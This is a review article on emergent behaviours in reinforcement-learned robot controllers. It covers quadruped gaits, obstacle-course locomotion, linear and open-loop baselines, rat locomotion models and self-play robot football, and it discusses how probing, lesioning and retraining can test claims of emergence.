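# Emergent behaviours in neural-network robot controllers: what analysis of trained policies has shown

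## What counts as an emergent behaviour, and what can count as evidence for one

A robot controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. Engineers used to write these programs by hand, often specifying even the order in which a walking robot lifts its feet. Many newer controllers are neural networks, which are large formulas built from simple arithmetic. A computer adjusts their numerical settings (the weights, or parameters) during training, and roboticists call the trained network a policy. Policies regularly do things that nobody explicitly programmed, such as trotting, jumping over gaps or crouching under obstacles, and the people who train them tend to call these behaviours emergent.

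The word "emergent" has no settled meaning. Roboticists mostly use it for behaviour that the training did not specify. Researchers on language models use it for abilities that small networks lack and large ones have, and people who study the insides of networks use it for structure that formed without anyone building it. Evidence for emergence in one sense is often not evidence for it in the others.

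### How a robot comes to trot

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error, making actions that lead to more reward more likely. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, applied it to the A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kilograms. The policy receives the robot's state and its own previous action a hundred times a second. The state consists of 30 numbers: the angles and speeds of the 12 leg joints, the roll and pitch of the body, and a yes-or-no ground contact reading for each foot. The policy returns a new action, 12 target angles for the joints, which a fixed spring-like rule converts into torques.

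Neither list mentions a gait. Nor does the reward, which the simulator computes at every step:

$$r = -20\,|v_x - v_{\text{target}}| - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\tau^{\top}\dot{q} + 20\,v_{\text{target}}$$

The first term penalizes the robot for moving forward slower or faster than a target speed. The next two penalize it for drifting sideways and for turning. The fourth penalizes energy use, measured as the mechanical power the 12 motors deliver, which is torque $\tau$ times joint speed $\dot{q}$, summed over the motors. The last term is a fixed bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen.

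Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total of these rewards, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. The factor $\gamma$, here 0.998, discounts the future, so that a reward five seconds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, write out the rule that improves the policy's weights $\theta$:

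$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,(R_t - b_t)\right]$$

$R_t$ is the reward that followed action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $b_t$ is the reward expected from that state, usually estimated by a second network called the critic. The update makes the action more likely in that state if the reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. Both groups used a variant, proximal policy optimisation, that limits how much a single update can change the policy.

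All this happens in simulation because training on a real robot would take too long. Fu and colleagues needed 1.5 billion steps, which would take a real robot almost six months at a hundred steps a second. A desktop computer with one graphics card ran them in about a day. The simulated robot first learned to stand still, which uses little energy, and only later to move. To help the policy work on a real robot, the simulator varied the friction of the ground, the load on the robot's back and the strength of its motors, a technique called domain randomisation. An extra module estimates such conditions from the robot's recent movements.

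At a target speed of 0.9 metres per second, the robot trotted, with diagonally opposite legs striking the ground together. It did so in simulation and then, without further training, on the real A1, which averaged 0.914 metres per second. Policies with the same settings but different target speeds walked at 0.375 metres per second and bounced at 1.5.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Long before RL reached walking robots, researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in computers and machines, were asking when a behaviour like the trot counts as emergent relative to its designers. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* that colleagues used the word "emergence" too freely, and they proposed a test with three conditions. The design condition is that someone built the system by specifying local interactions in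 one language. The observation condition is that an observer who fully knows the design describes what the running system does in another language. The surprise condition is that the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to that observer.

Simulated wasps build elaborate nests by placing bricks according to a lookup table, and this behaviour passes the test for emergence. Wall-following fails the test in a robot with one routine that avoids obstacles and another that seeks walls, because anyone who knows the two routines can predict it. Flocking in simulated birds passed when it was new in 1987 but arguably no longer did by 1999, because computer graphics had made it familiar.

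The trot fits two of the conditions well, because its designers worked with joint angles, torques and a reward formula, while an observer describes gaits. Whether it meets the condition of surprise depends on the observer. Zoologists had explained decades earlier that horses change gait to save energy, and Fu and colleagues set out to check that the same principle would produce gaits in a robot. The trot was therefore not surprising to its designers, though it would be to a newcomer. Ronald and colleagues accept that surprise varies in this way, but the variation makes "emergent" an awkward label to use as a scientific finding.

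Ronald and Sipper (2001) later applied the test to robots in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, which raised a different difficulty. They judge that robots whose behaviour comes from simulated evolution pass the test, but note that engineers usually state the fitness function, evolution's counterpart of a reward, in the language of behaviour. Engineers usually state RL rewards this way too. "Move forward at 0.9 metres per second" already describes a behaviour, so moving forward at that speed is not emergent, however obscure the network's workings are. A trotting gait can still be emergent, because the reward does not specify how the robot should move forward.

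A stricter definition drops surprise and calls a behaviour emergent if nobody rewarded it directly, demonstrated it or built it in. One can check this by reading the reward, the training data and the code. Under this definition, the same gait can be emergent in one policy but not in another. Fu and colleagues wanted a single policy for all speeds, but training it directly produced only walking and trotting, with no bounce at high speed. They then had the new policy begin by imitating the three specialists. In that policy the trot at 0.9 metres per second is a demonstrated behaviour, though nobody could tell this from film of the robot.

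The meaning tied to network size comes from research on language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In their data, GPT-3's score on three-digit addition and subtraction was close to zero at every size below 13 billion parameters, then jumped at that size. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether a behaviour is surprising given the design, so even one that the reward explicitly requires would qualify if small networks could not learn it and larger ones could. The A1's trot does not currently qualify, because Fu and colleagues report results for only one network size.

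Jumps of this kind can come from the scoring. Suppose a robot must clear ten hurdles in a row and the score counts only completed courses. If larger networks raise the chance of clearing each hurdle from 70% to 95%, the completion rate goes from about 3% to 60%, and a steady improvement looks like a sudden one. Wei and colleagues saw this problem on six of their own tasks, where a smoother measure had been improving at sizes where the main score was still flat. Other researchers have since argued that scoring produces most such jumps.

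The remaining meaning concerns what forms inside the network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a small grid. The agent had no built-in model of the game or procedure for looking ahead, but its internal activity contained something like a plan, which represented whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction. The counterpart in the A1 would be a clock, a combination of units that tracks how far through a stride the robot is and sets which legs lift next. The A1 need not have one, because its policy carries almost no memory from step to step and the rhythm could equally well come from the loop between network and body, with each leg position leading to the command that produces the next.

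### Watching, and comparing with a control

Five kinds of evidence can support or weaken a claim that a behaviour is emergent: watching the robot, comparing measurements with a control, probing, intervening, and retraining with several sizes and seeds (a seed is the random starting point of a training run).

Watching a robot establishes less about its behaviour than the videos suggest. The contact sensors in the A1's feet show that the diagonal pairs land together, so the robot trots, but they don't show why.

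A control is a second training run that differs in one respect. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy penalty, the robot tapped its feet at high frequency, a movement that would burn out real motors. When they kept the penalty but trained on flat ground instead of slightly rough ground, all ten runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. The gaits therefore depend on the rough ground as well as the energy penalty, though the paper's title mentions only energy. Neither control shows that saving energy favours a trot over another decent gait. Better evidence for that comes from a conventional controller programmed to walk, trot and bounce at a range of speeds. At around 0.9 metres per second, it used the least energy when trotting.

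### Reading a network, and changing it

Comparisons of this sort do not examine the network's internal activity. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to read a quantity from that activity. For the trot, one would record the activity $a$ of the 128 units in a layer over many strides, fit weights $w$ so that $w^{\top}a + b$ matches the stage of the stride, and test the fit on held-out strides. If the fit held there, the stage of the stride could be read from the layer's activity.

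Reading the stage of the stride from the network's activations with a probe would not mean much on its own. The joint angles that enter the network already nearly determine the stage, so a probe on the raw input might do as well. Bush and colleagues checked for this problem by training the same kind of probe on the raw Sokoban board, where it did far worse. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews further safeguards, such as running the probe on a network with random weights, or scrambling the labels to see whether the probe can memorise them. None of these safeguards resolves his main objection, which is that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

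Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks can retain information they don't need for their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could never help with an answer. Probes still told past from present with about 80% accuracy, much as they did with networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word representations. When the networks started with random ones, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

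The probe can also be at fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out the weight that a linear probe puts on each of the main directions in which a network's activity varies:

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the covariance between activity along that direction and the target quantity, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that activity, $n$ is the number of samples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights that many researchers set to zero. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has a small chance covariance, of the order of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Without the penalty, its weight is then of the order of $1/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. The probe therefore gives large weights to the directions along which activity varies least, and these may have no effect on the network's output. In a small test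 network, the unpenalised probe had about a fortieth of the error of a penalised one, but pushing the activity along its directions barely changed the output. In the language model Llama-2-7B, changing the activity along the direction that such a probe had found for a person's birth year brought the model's answers no closer to the intended year than making no change.

Robot controllers can also encode information without acting on it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction named a different object from the one the models had learned to pick up in that scene. Probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly from the networks' activity. In simulation, the two probed VLAs still went for the old object in 86.5%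 and 96.5% of trials.

Intervention directly tests whether a network uses a signal in its internal activity. Researchers change the signal and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. If some direction in the activity of the A1's network served as a clock, setting it half a stride ahead should make the other diagonal pair of legs lift, while speed and posture stay roughly the same. Bush and colleagues did the equivalent in Sokoban when they steered the agent by writing altered plans into its activity.

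Cruder interventions are harder to interpret. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) silenced blocks of units in small policies that balance a pole or swing up a pendulum. These lesions sometimes ruined the behaviour, but one policy balanced its pole as well as before with 30% of its first layer switched off, and some lesions in other policies raised the score. If a lesion has no effect, the units may do nothing, or other units may carry the same information. A lesion that makes a robot fall over shows only that it removed something necessary, which may not be what the experimenter had in mind.

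Meyes and colleagues also revised their explanation of lesion failures to fit new results. They proposed that lesions cause failure when the remaining units track the motor command too closely. One lesion caused failure even though it left the units barely tracking the command, so they extended the idea to cover that case. On the pendulum, close tracking went with higher scores, so they made the idea depend on the task. Each step is reasonable, but the data that prompted a version of the idea cannot count as evidence for that version.

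Labels such as "trot unit" carry the same risk. Among 128 units with no connection to the trot, about six will pass a one-in-twenty significance test by chance, and an experimenter who names units after looking at the results will find them. To guard against this, the experimenter can write down a prediction in advance and test it on a new training run, speed or task. In 1999, Ronald and colleagues suggested a version of their test in which observers similarly record their expectations first. Bush and colleagues chose the concepts they would look for before they fitted any probe.

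### Retraining, and how large "large" is

None of this shows whether size caused a behaviour. Finding out requires training networks of several sizes, several times each. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small networks on addition, then tested them on numbers longer than any in their training. Below a minimum size, every run failed. Above it, most runs either clearly succeeded or clearly failed, and the share of successes rose gradually with size. With only one network per size, a plot could have shown a sudden leap or, on a related counting task, a nearly straight line, depending on the seed. The split between success and failure remained under a smoother measure, so the choice of measure does not explain it. For the A1, the useful figure would be the share of runs that trot at each network size.

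These networks are small. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* that RL policies that read joint and body states usually have 2 to 5 layers. Their own networks have up to 1,024, and performance jumps suddenly at certain depths. The A1's policy has 3 layers with 128 units in each hidden layer, or a few tens of thousands of parameters. GPT-3 had several hundred thousand times as many when its arithmetic improved. Any claim that one network is larger than another also needs to specify whether it refers to width, depth or parameter count, because parameters grow roughly with the square of a network's width but only in proportion to its depth. A network of 4 layers and 2,048 units per layer has about 35 million parameters, while one of 32 layers and 256 units per layer has about 2 million.

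VLAs have billions of parameters and learn mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so comparing a VLA with a walking policy varies the training method as well as the size. Retraining a VLA many times also takes far more computation than repeating a day's run on a desktop computer. Even for language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues avoided full retraining by scrambling the last layers of trained networks and continuing training from there, 80 times for each setting.

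## Gaits and jumps that nobody programmed

In 2017, researchers usually taught simulated bodies to walk by adjusting the reward by hand until the movement looked right, or by deriving the reward from demonstrations. Heess and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, kept the reward simple and made the terrain difficult instead. They expected the obstacles to bring out skills that they had not specifically rewarded.

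The experiments used three bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The planar walker has two legs and six powered joints, and it moves only in a vertical plane, so it cannot fall sideways. The quadruped has short legs and eight powered joints, and the humanoid has 21 powered joints. For every training episode, a program generated a new course from hurdles, gaps, uneven ground, walls to steer around, and platforms to jump onto or duck under. Each policy received the body's joint angles and speeds and the heights of the terrain around it. The walker's policy received heights at 50 points, from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres ahead.

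The walker earned this reward at every step:

$$r = 10\,v_x + 0.5\,n_z - |\Delta_h - 1.2| - 10\,I[\Delta_h < 0.3] - 0.1\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

Here $v_x$ is forward speed, $n_z$ runs from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down, $\Delta_h$ is the height of the torso above the feet, and $u$ is the set of motor commands. The term with $I$ subtracts 10 whenever the torso sinks below 0.3 metres. None of the terms involves obstacles, and the third penalises crouching, but only slightly. Lowering the torso by half a metre reduces the reward by 0.5 per step, as much as slowing down by 0.05 metres per second, while a walker stuck in front of a platform loses all its reward for speed.

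Jumping can develop from the random variation in a policy's actions during training. This variation occasionally carries the walker over a low hurdle, and training reinforces the actions that let it continue. Heess and colleagues point out that this would hardly ever happen if all the hurdles were tall.

By the end of training, the walker jumped over gaps and over hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and crouched under platforms. The quadruped climbed over some obstacles and walked around others. The humanoid also got past gaps, hurdles and walls, although its reward penalised it for leaving the centre of the track. These skills are emergent in the strict sense, but the designers shaped the outcome in other ways. They ended an episode when the humanoid's head dropped too low, which discouraged crawling. They also split the policy into one part for the body and one for the terrain, which made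 learning much faster than in an ordinary fully connected network.

### What Heess and colleagues measured

The evidence for the skills is video and time-lapse images, which are enough to show that a walker can jump, because it could hardly get past a tall hurdle otherwise. Heess and colleagues give no success rates for the obstacles, so it is unclear how often the policies succeed. They describe the walker's skills as robust across seeds, but the humanoid's gaits varied widely from one seed to the next, and they chose to show several of the better ones.

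The paper reports two measured comparisons. In the first, one walker trained on courses where the hurdles grew gradually taller, and another trained on courses that mixed low and high hurdles throughout. The walker trained on gradually taller hurdles improved faster on both easy and hard test courses. In the second, walkers and quadrupeds trained on either flat ground or hurdles, then faced changes in friction, slope, surface or motor strength. Training on hurdles helped in some of these tests. Both comparisons use policies the paper describes as "representative", so a lucky random seed could account for part of the difference.

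The measurements therefore concern learning speed and robustness, not the jumps and crouches that made the work well known. Heess and colleagues did not test whether these skills depended on the network's size, or look inside the network for features such as units whose activity follows the walking cycle.

### Changing the reward and the ground

A reward for saving energy does not specify a gait by itself. The A1 robot trained by Fu and colleagues lost its clean gaits when they removed either the energy penalty or the slight roughness of the ground. With the same basic reward but sharper bumps and wider variation in friction and load, the robot learned an irregular walk, and on loose planks its footfalls followed no fixed rhythm.

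In simulation, the trained policies used 65% less energy per metre than a conventional controller when walking, 47% less when trotting and 3% less when bouncing. The conventional controller did not optimise how the legs swing, so it was not a strong baseline.

Fu and colleagues also compare their robot with animals using the Froude number, $v^2/gh$, where $v$ is speed, $g$ is gravity and $h$ is hip height. Animals of similar build tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot trotted at 0.316, close to the 0.30 at which sheep change gait. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters chose the robot's three target speeds, which roughly determined its Froude numbers. Three speeds are also too few to locate where the robot changes gait.

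Saving energy does not explain every change of gait. In *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024) trained a simulated A1 to cross eight gaps, each 14 to 20 centimetres wide, with 14 centimetres of ground between them. The robot trotted up to the first gap and then pronked, jumping with all four feet together. After the switch, its cost of transport, which is power divided by weight and speed, rose from 0.84 to 0.93, and its feet hit the ground harder. It sped up to 1.5 metres per second, although going faster than 1 metre per second earned no extra reward.

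Part of this behaviour was built in, because the policy controls four oscillators, one for each leg, which produce a rhythm even before training. On the gap courses, though, the oscillators were not coupled, so the policy had to learn the timing between the legs. When the experimenters imposed a fixed timing, the success rate fell to 48% for a walk, 25% for a bound and 13% for a trot. Those figures come from only 14 attempts at four gaps each, but they are the most direct evidence that the terrain favoured a gait other than these three. Shafiee and colleagues add that gaps of another shape would probably have produced something other than a pronk.

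The researchers attribute the switch to viability, meaning the avoidance of falls. To test this, they trained 64 policies, one for each combination of four possible weights on three parts of the reward: viability, energy and peak force. The best policy, with a high weight on viability and low weights on the others, crossed 99.25% of 2,400 gaps. Another crossed 98.67% with no weight on energy or peak force, so the robot does not need those terms to learn the crossing. On the gap courses, however, the "viability" term rewards forward progress, and all 16 policies without it stood still, as expected. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of avoiding falls from that of getting across the gaps.

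Shafiee and colleagues also had a real A1 robot cross four gaps of up to 30 centimetres, and it switched to a pronk and back. It received the gap positions from a matching simulation instead of sensing them.

### Shrinking the controller

One way to test whether gaits depend on the capacity of a large network is to train a very simple controller. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) tried one with no hidden layers. In this linear policy, $a = Ws + b$, each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings $s$ plus a constant, with random noise added for exploration. A slightly richer version first passes the readings through sine functions with fixed random weights.

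Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the training too. Their method changes the weights $M$ of a linear policy at random, runs the policy with each change added and then subtracted, and moves the weights towards whatever earned more:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left[r(M+\nu\delta_k) - r(M-\nu\delta_k)\right]\delta_k$$

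Each $\delta_k$ is a random change, $\nu$ sets its size, $r$ is the total reward of a run, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards from the $b$ most promising changes.

Both groups used six standard MuJoCo tasks, in which a simulated body earns reward mainly for moving forward in a world without obstacles. The first three columns of scores come from Rajeswaran and colleagues, who took the neural network's results from a public website. The last column comes from Mania and colleagues.

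| Task | Linear policy | Linear policy on sine features | Neural network | Linear policy, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 | 365 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 | 3,909 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 | 6,722 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 | 11,600 |

The plain linear policy scored at most 14% below the neural network on any task, and far above it on the swimmer. These scores slightly overstate how well the simple policies perform. The first two columns are for policies with exploration noise switched off. With it on, the plain linear scores were 1% to 14% lower. The last column gives the best result from all the training settings Mania and colleagues tried. When they fixed the settings and ran 100 new seeds, training succeeded about 70% of the time on most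 tasks but only 20% on the walker.

A high score does not necessarily mean good walking. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which it stays up, so one that stands still for the full 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. Most of the neural network's 6,482 points could have come from not falling over. The best linear policy scored 11,600, and staying up can account for less than half of that. Linear policies trained on the same reward developed different gaits. Depending on the seed, some hopped on one leg, walked backwards or swirled along.

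Larger networks do perform better on some of these tasks. After 10 million steps on the half-cheetah, the linear policy of Mania and colleagues had reached a score of 5,024, against about 11,500 for a neural network trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used RL method. Rajeswaran and colleagues made the tasks harder, for example by starting the walker flat on the ground in some episodes. On these harder tasks, policies with more sine features scored higher, and the one with 500 scored highest, slightly ahead of a neural network. The plain linear policy still got up and moved forward, but with a less efficient gait.

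A controller can do without sensors as well. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint along a fixed wave:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the target angle of joint $i$. A search algorithm finds the size $a_i$, timing $\varphi_i$ and centre $b_i$ of each joint's wave, plus two frequencies shared by all joints, one for each half of the wave. That makes about a dozen numbers, and the whole movement can be computed before the robot takes a step. On five of the six tasks (the humanoid was left out), with ten seeds each, this controller did about as well as neural networks trained with proximal policy optimisation, which had 800 times as many parameters. Soft actor-critic (SAC) did better on every task except the swimmer.

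The SAC policy was faster than the waves in simulation but slower on a real cat-sized quadruped with springs in its joints. Its speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, because it sent rapid, jerky commands. With the waves, speed fell only from 0.55 to 0.36. Domain randomisation might have helped SAC, but Raffin and colleagues deliberately left it out.

SAC's performance dropped quickly when they added noise to one sensor. However, the waves worked without any sensors, and a SAC policy trained with the noise learned to ignore the noisy sensor. So if lesioning a network damages a signal and ruins the gait, that policy relied on the signal, but the gait itself may not require it.

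The designers built the rhythm into these wave controllers, so it is not emergent. The search only has to find how the joints coordinate.

### Natural movement

Training with reward alone has often failed to make simulated animals move like real ones. In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two policies to make a simulated rat run at a set speed. One started from random weights. The other sent its commands through a network that had already learned to imitate recordings of real rats, and whose weights stayed fixed.

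The policy trained from scratch reached 2 metres per second, but its movement was jittery and unlike a rat's. The policy built on imitation had footfalls much like those of real rodents, but it could not exceed about 0.6 metres per second, near the top speed in the recordings. Both the natural movement and the speed limit came from imitating the recordings. When the researchers loosened the link to the recordings by adding more noise to the body signals during the imitation stage, the rat ran faster but less naturally.

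The rat-like gait was learned from demonstrations, so it does not count as emergent. The comparison also does not establish that natural movement requires imitation, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately left extra terms out of the reward. Fu and colleagues' A1 robot also moved badly until its reward included an energy term, and a similar term might have calmed the rat's movements.

Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, obtained natural gaits in a similar rat body without recordings. Their controller, Rat NCAP, copies the known wiring of circuits in the mammalian spinal cord, with separate units for individual types of nerve cell. They tuned the part that generates the rhythm before training, then froze it. Training adjusted only the parts that process sensory input and drive the joints, using the random search method of Mania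 and colleagues. The reward was for matching a target speed on flat ground, with a posture term for standing.

The rat walked at low speeds, trotted at medium ones and bounded at high ones. It also switched between these gaits when the speed command rose during a run, although it had trained only at constant speeds. Ordinary neural networks given the same task earned a similar or lower reward and moved unnaturally.

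The rhythm circuit is made of known cell types, so its designers could test what produces the trot by reducing the activity of some of them. When they silenced two types, V0v and V0d, the trot became a bound, as it does in mice that lack these cells. The trot survived until activity in the two types fell to about 35% of normal, and the bound had replaced it by about 10%. Silencing two populations of another type, V3, left the trot intact. This is good evidence about what causes the gait, but the gait was largely built in, since the same kind of circuit model had already produced gaits without a body. Some other features, such as the way each foot brakes and then pushes during a step, came from neither the reward nor the rhythm circuit alone. Compared with real rats, the model still takes steps that are too long at medium speeds and bends its knees and elbows too little as its legs swing.

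### Dividing the credit

No experiment has varied reward, terrain, body, prior structure and network size together, so nobody knows how much each contributes to a gait. The evidence is strongest for reward and terrain, because Fu and colleagues changed one at a time and the gait changed with it. Yet in some cases the ordinary networks that Bhattasali and colleagues trained achieved about the same reward as Rat NCAP while moving quite differently. Many gaits can score about equally well under a simple reward, and prior structure or the random seed then determines which one emerges.

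The evidence on the body's role is less direct. Heess and colleagues found that uneven ground was surprisingly hard for their quadruped and attributed this to its short legs, but did not test longer ones. The way a body turns commands into force clearly matters. The rat that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch could not climb out of a bowl when its policy set joint torques directly, but could when the policy set target positions, though it still moved unnaturally. Rat NCAP earned its highest reward with simulated pairs of opposing muscles and its lowest with direct torques.

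A gait on flat ground does not need a large network, since a dozen numbers can produce one. Whether jumping and crouching need one is unknown, because none of these very small controllers faced an obstacle course. Raffin's waves could not produce a well-timed jump over a hurdle, because they receive no information about the terrain. A linear policy could receive the terrain heights, but it would have to respond to them with the same fixed weights in every posture, and that may not be enough. Wang and colleagues found sudden improvements at certain network depths, so size may matter. To find out, researchers could train linear policies and networks of several sizes on the courses of Heess and colleagues, with many seeds each, and count how many clear the hurdles.

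## Robots that learned to play football

The designers of an obstacle course decide how hard it is, but in a game much of the difficulty comes from the opponent. Self-play trains a policy against copies of itself, often saved from earlier in training, so that the opponent improves as the policy does. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues at Google DeepMind used self-play to teach small humanoid robots to play one-on-one football.

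The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 centimetres tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 powered joints. Forty times a second, its policy receives joint angles and motion-sensor readings from the last five time steps, along with the current positions of the ball, the opponent and the goals. It returns a target angle for each joint. Cameras around the pitch track the players and the ball, so the robot does not need onboard vision. The policy has three hidden layers and about 170,000 parameters. It trained entirely in simulation, with domain randomisation and random pushes, and then ran on the real robots unchanged.

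### What each stage rewarded

The researchers first trained two separate policies. One learned to score against an untrained opponent, which fell over almost at once and stayed down. The other learned to get up from the ground by matching poses from a scripted routine.

A new policy then learned the full game. At first it imitated the getting-up policy when it was on the ground and the scoring policy when it was upright. The pressure to imitate fell to zero once the critic's estimate of future reward passed a set threshold. The new policy played against copies of itself from the first quarter of its training, and against an untrained opponent.

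These are the weights on each part of the reward:

| Part of the reward | Scoring policy | Getting-up policy | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| Conceding a goal (penalty) | 0 | – | 1,000 |
| Speed towards the ball | 0.05 | – | 0.05 |
| Forward speed | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| Moving towards an opponent less than 1 metre away (penalty) | 1 | – | 1 |
| Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area (penalty) | – | – | 0.5 |
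| Keeping the torso upright | 0.015 | – | 0.02 |
| Torque at the knees (penalty) | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| Matching a target pose | – | 1 | – |

Getting up had its own reward and model poses, so it is a trained skill. The reward also covered walking forward, but not the style of walking. The robot pushes off from the edges of its feet and turns by spinning on one corner of a foot, though the researchers specified neither movement. Kicking is a mixed case because it emerged in the scoring policy without a specific reward, but the full-game policy first learned it by imitating the scoring policy.

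The best candidate for an emergent tactic is blocking. When the opponent has the ball, the robot moves onto the line between the ball and its own goal. The reward in the full game penalises conceding, which encourages defence of some kind, but no part of it is based on that line. The robot could not have learned the tactic from the scoring policy either, because that policy was trained without a penalty for conceding and never faced an opponent that stayed on its feet.

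It is less clear that self-play produced the blocking. The full game introduced competent opponents and the penalty for conceding at the same time, and no experiment separated their effects. Haarnoja and colleagues trained some policies against six fixed opponents instead of copies of themselves. These policies did slightly worse than the self-play policies, even though the evaluation used the same six opponents. The researchers do not report whether these policies blocked shots. If they did, training against any opponent able to score might be enough to produce blocking.

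Training the two skills separately mattered. Policies trained without this separation and rewarded only for goals learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. When the other rewards were added, still without separate training, the policies got up and then stood still.

### Testing the skills

Haarnoja and colleagues compared the learned movements with the OP3's scripted ones on the real robot, using ten trials of each. The learned policy walked at 0.57 metres per second, against 0.20 for the script, and turned about four times as fast. It got up in 0.93 seconds, against 2.52. Standing kicks were about equally fast, at 2.02 metres per second for the policy and 2.07 for the script. The policy reached 2.77 metres per second with a run-up, which the scripted kick cannot use because it does not take the ball's position into account.

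The robot fell in 3 of 13 trials of the fast turn and in none of the 10 trials of the scripted turn. The scripts are also a modest standard for comparison. Other researchers had tuned a walking controller for a simulated OP3 to reach 0.45 metres per second, although their simulated motors were unrealistically strong.

The researchers mapped the robot's movements by treating each posture as a point in a space with 20 dimensions, one per joint. They then used a method called UMAP to compress this space to three dimensions while keeping similar postures close together. The scripted walk formed a closed ring because it repeats exactly. The learned gaits formed spirals, with fast running and slow walking in different parts of the map. In full matches, the many gaits filled a dense ball, while kicking and getting up formed four distinct loops.

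Haarnoja and colleagues suggest that getting up varies so little because its training used scripted poses. Kicking also varies little, even though its training used no such poses. They attribute this to mechanics, because there are few ways to swing a leg as fast as possible. A narrow range of movement is therefore not a reliable sign that someone trained a behaviour directly. The map is drawn from joint angles, so it shows the robot's movements but not the network's internal activity.

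Repeated set pieces gave stronger evidence. In one, the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds. It scored in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the real pitch, where it got up and kicked the ball every time.

Other set pieces tested the response to an opponent. In ten simulated trials with the opponent next to the ball, the robot walked onto the line between the ball and its own goal before approaching the ball. In ten control trials with the opponent elsewhere, it went straight to the ball. On the real pitch, with the opponent standing in its way, the robot walked around the opponent in all ten trials and scored in nine. With the opponent off to one side, it took the direct route in 14 trials and scored in 13. For reasons the researchers do not know, the robot took about 30 short steps to reach the ball when defending, compared with 20 longer ones when the opponent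 was away from the ball.

These controls show that the opponent's position changes what the policy does. The opponent stood still in every trial, so they don't show how the policy reacts to an opponent's moves. The detour around the opponent also came partly from the training rewards, which subtracted 1 point per step for walking straight at a nearby opponent and added only 0.05 for a forward speed of half a metre per second.

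### What the critic's estimates can show

The last analysis concerned the critic, which here estimates the total future reward if the robot takes a given action in a given situation and then follows its policy.

Haarnoja and colleagues gave the critic invented game situations, changed one thing at a time and mapped its estimates. With the ball at the robot's feet, the estimate was high if the ball was moving towards the goal or staying within reach, and much lower if the opponent stood between the ball and the goal. They then varied the robot's position. When the opponent was far from the ball, the estimate was highest where the robot could shoot. When the opponent was close to the ball, ridges of high value appeared between the ball and the robot's own goal, which is where the robot went in the set piece.

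The robot does not use the critic during a match, so these maps do not necessarily show what guides its play. A policy that ignored the opponent and always shot straight at the goal would still have many shots blocked by an opponent in the way. It would receive less reward in those situations, so an accurate critic would learn to give them lower values. The critic would then respond to the opponent even though the policy did not. The ridges could arise in the same way, because a robot standing there would block some shots by accident.

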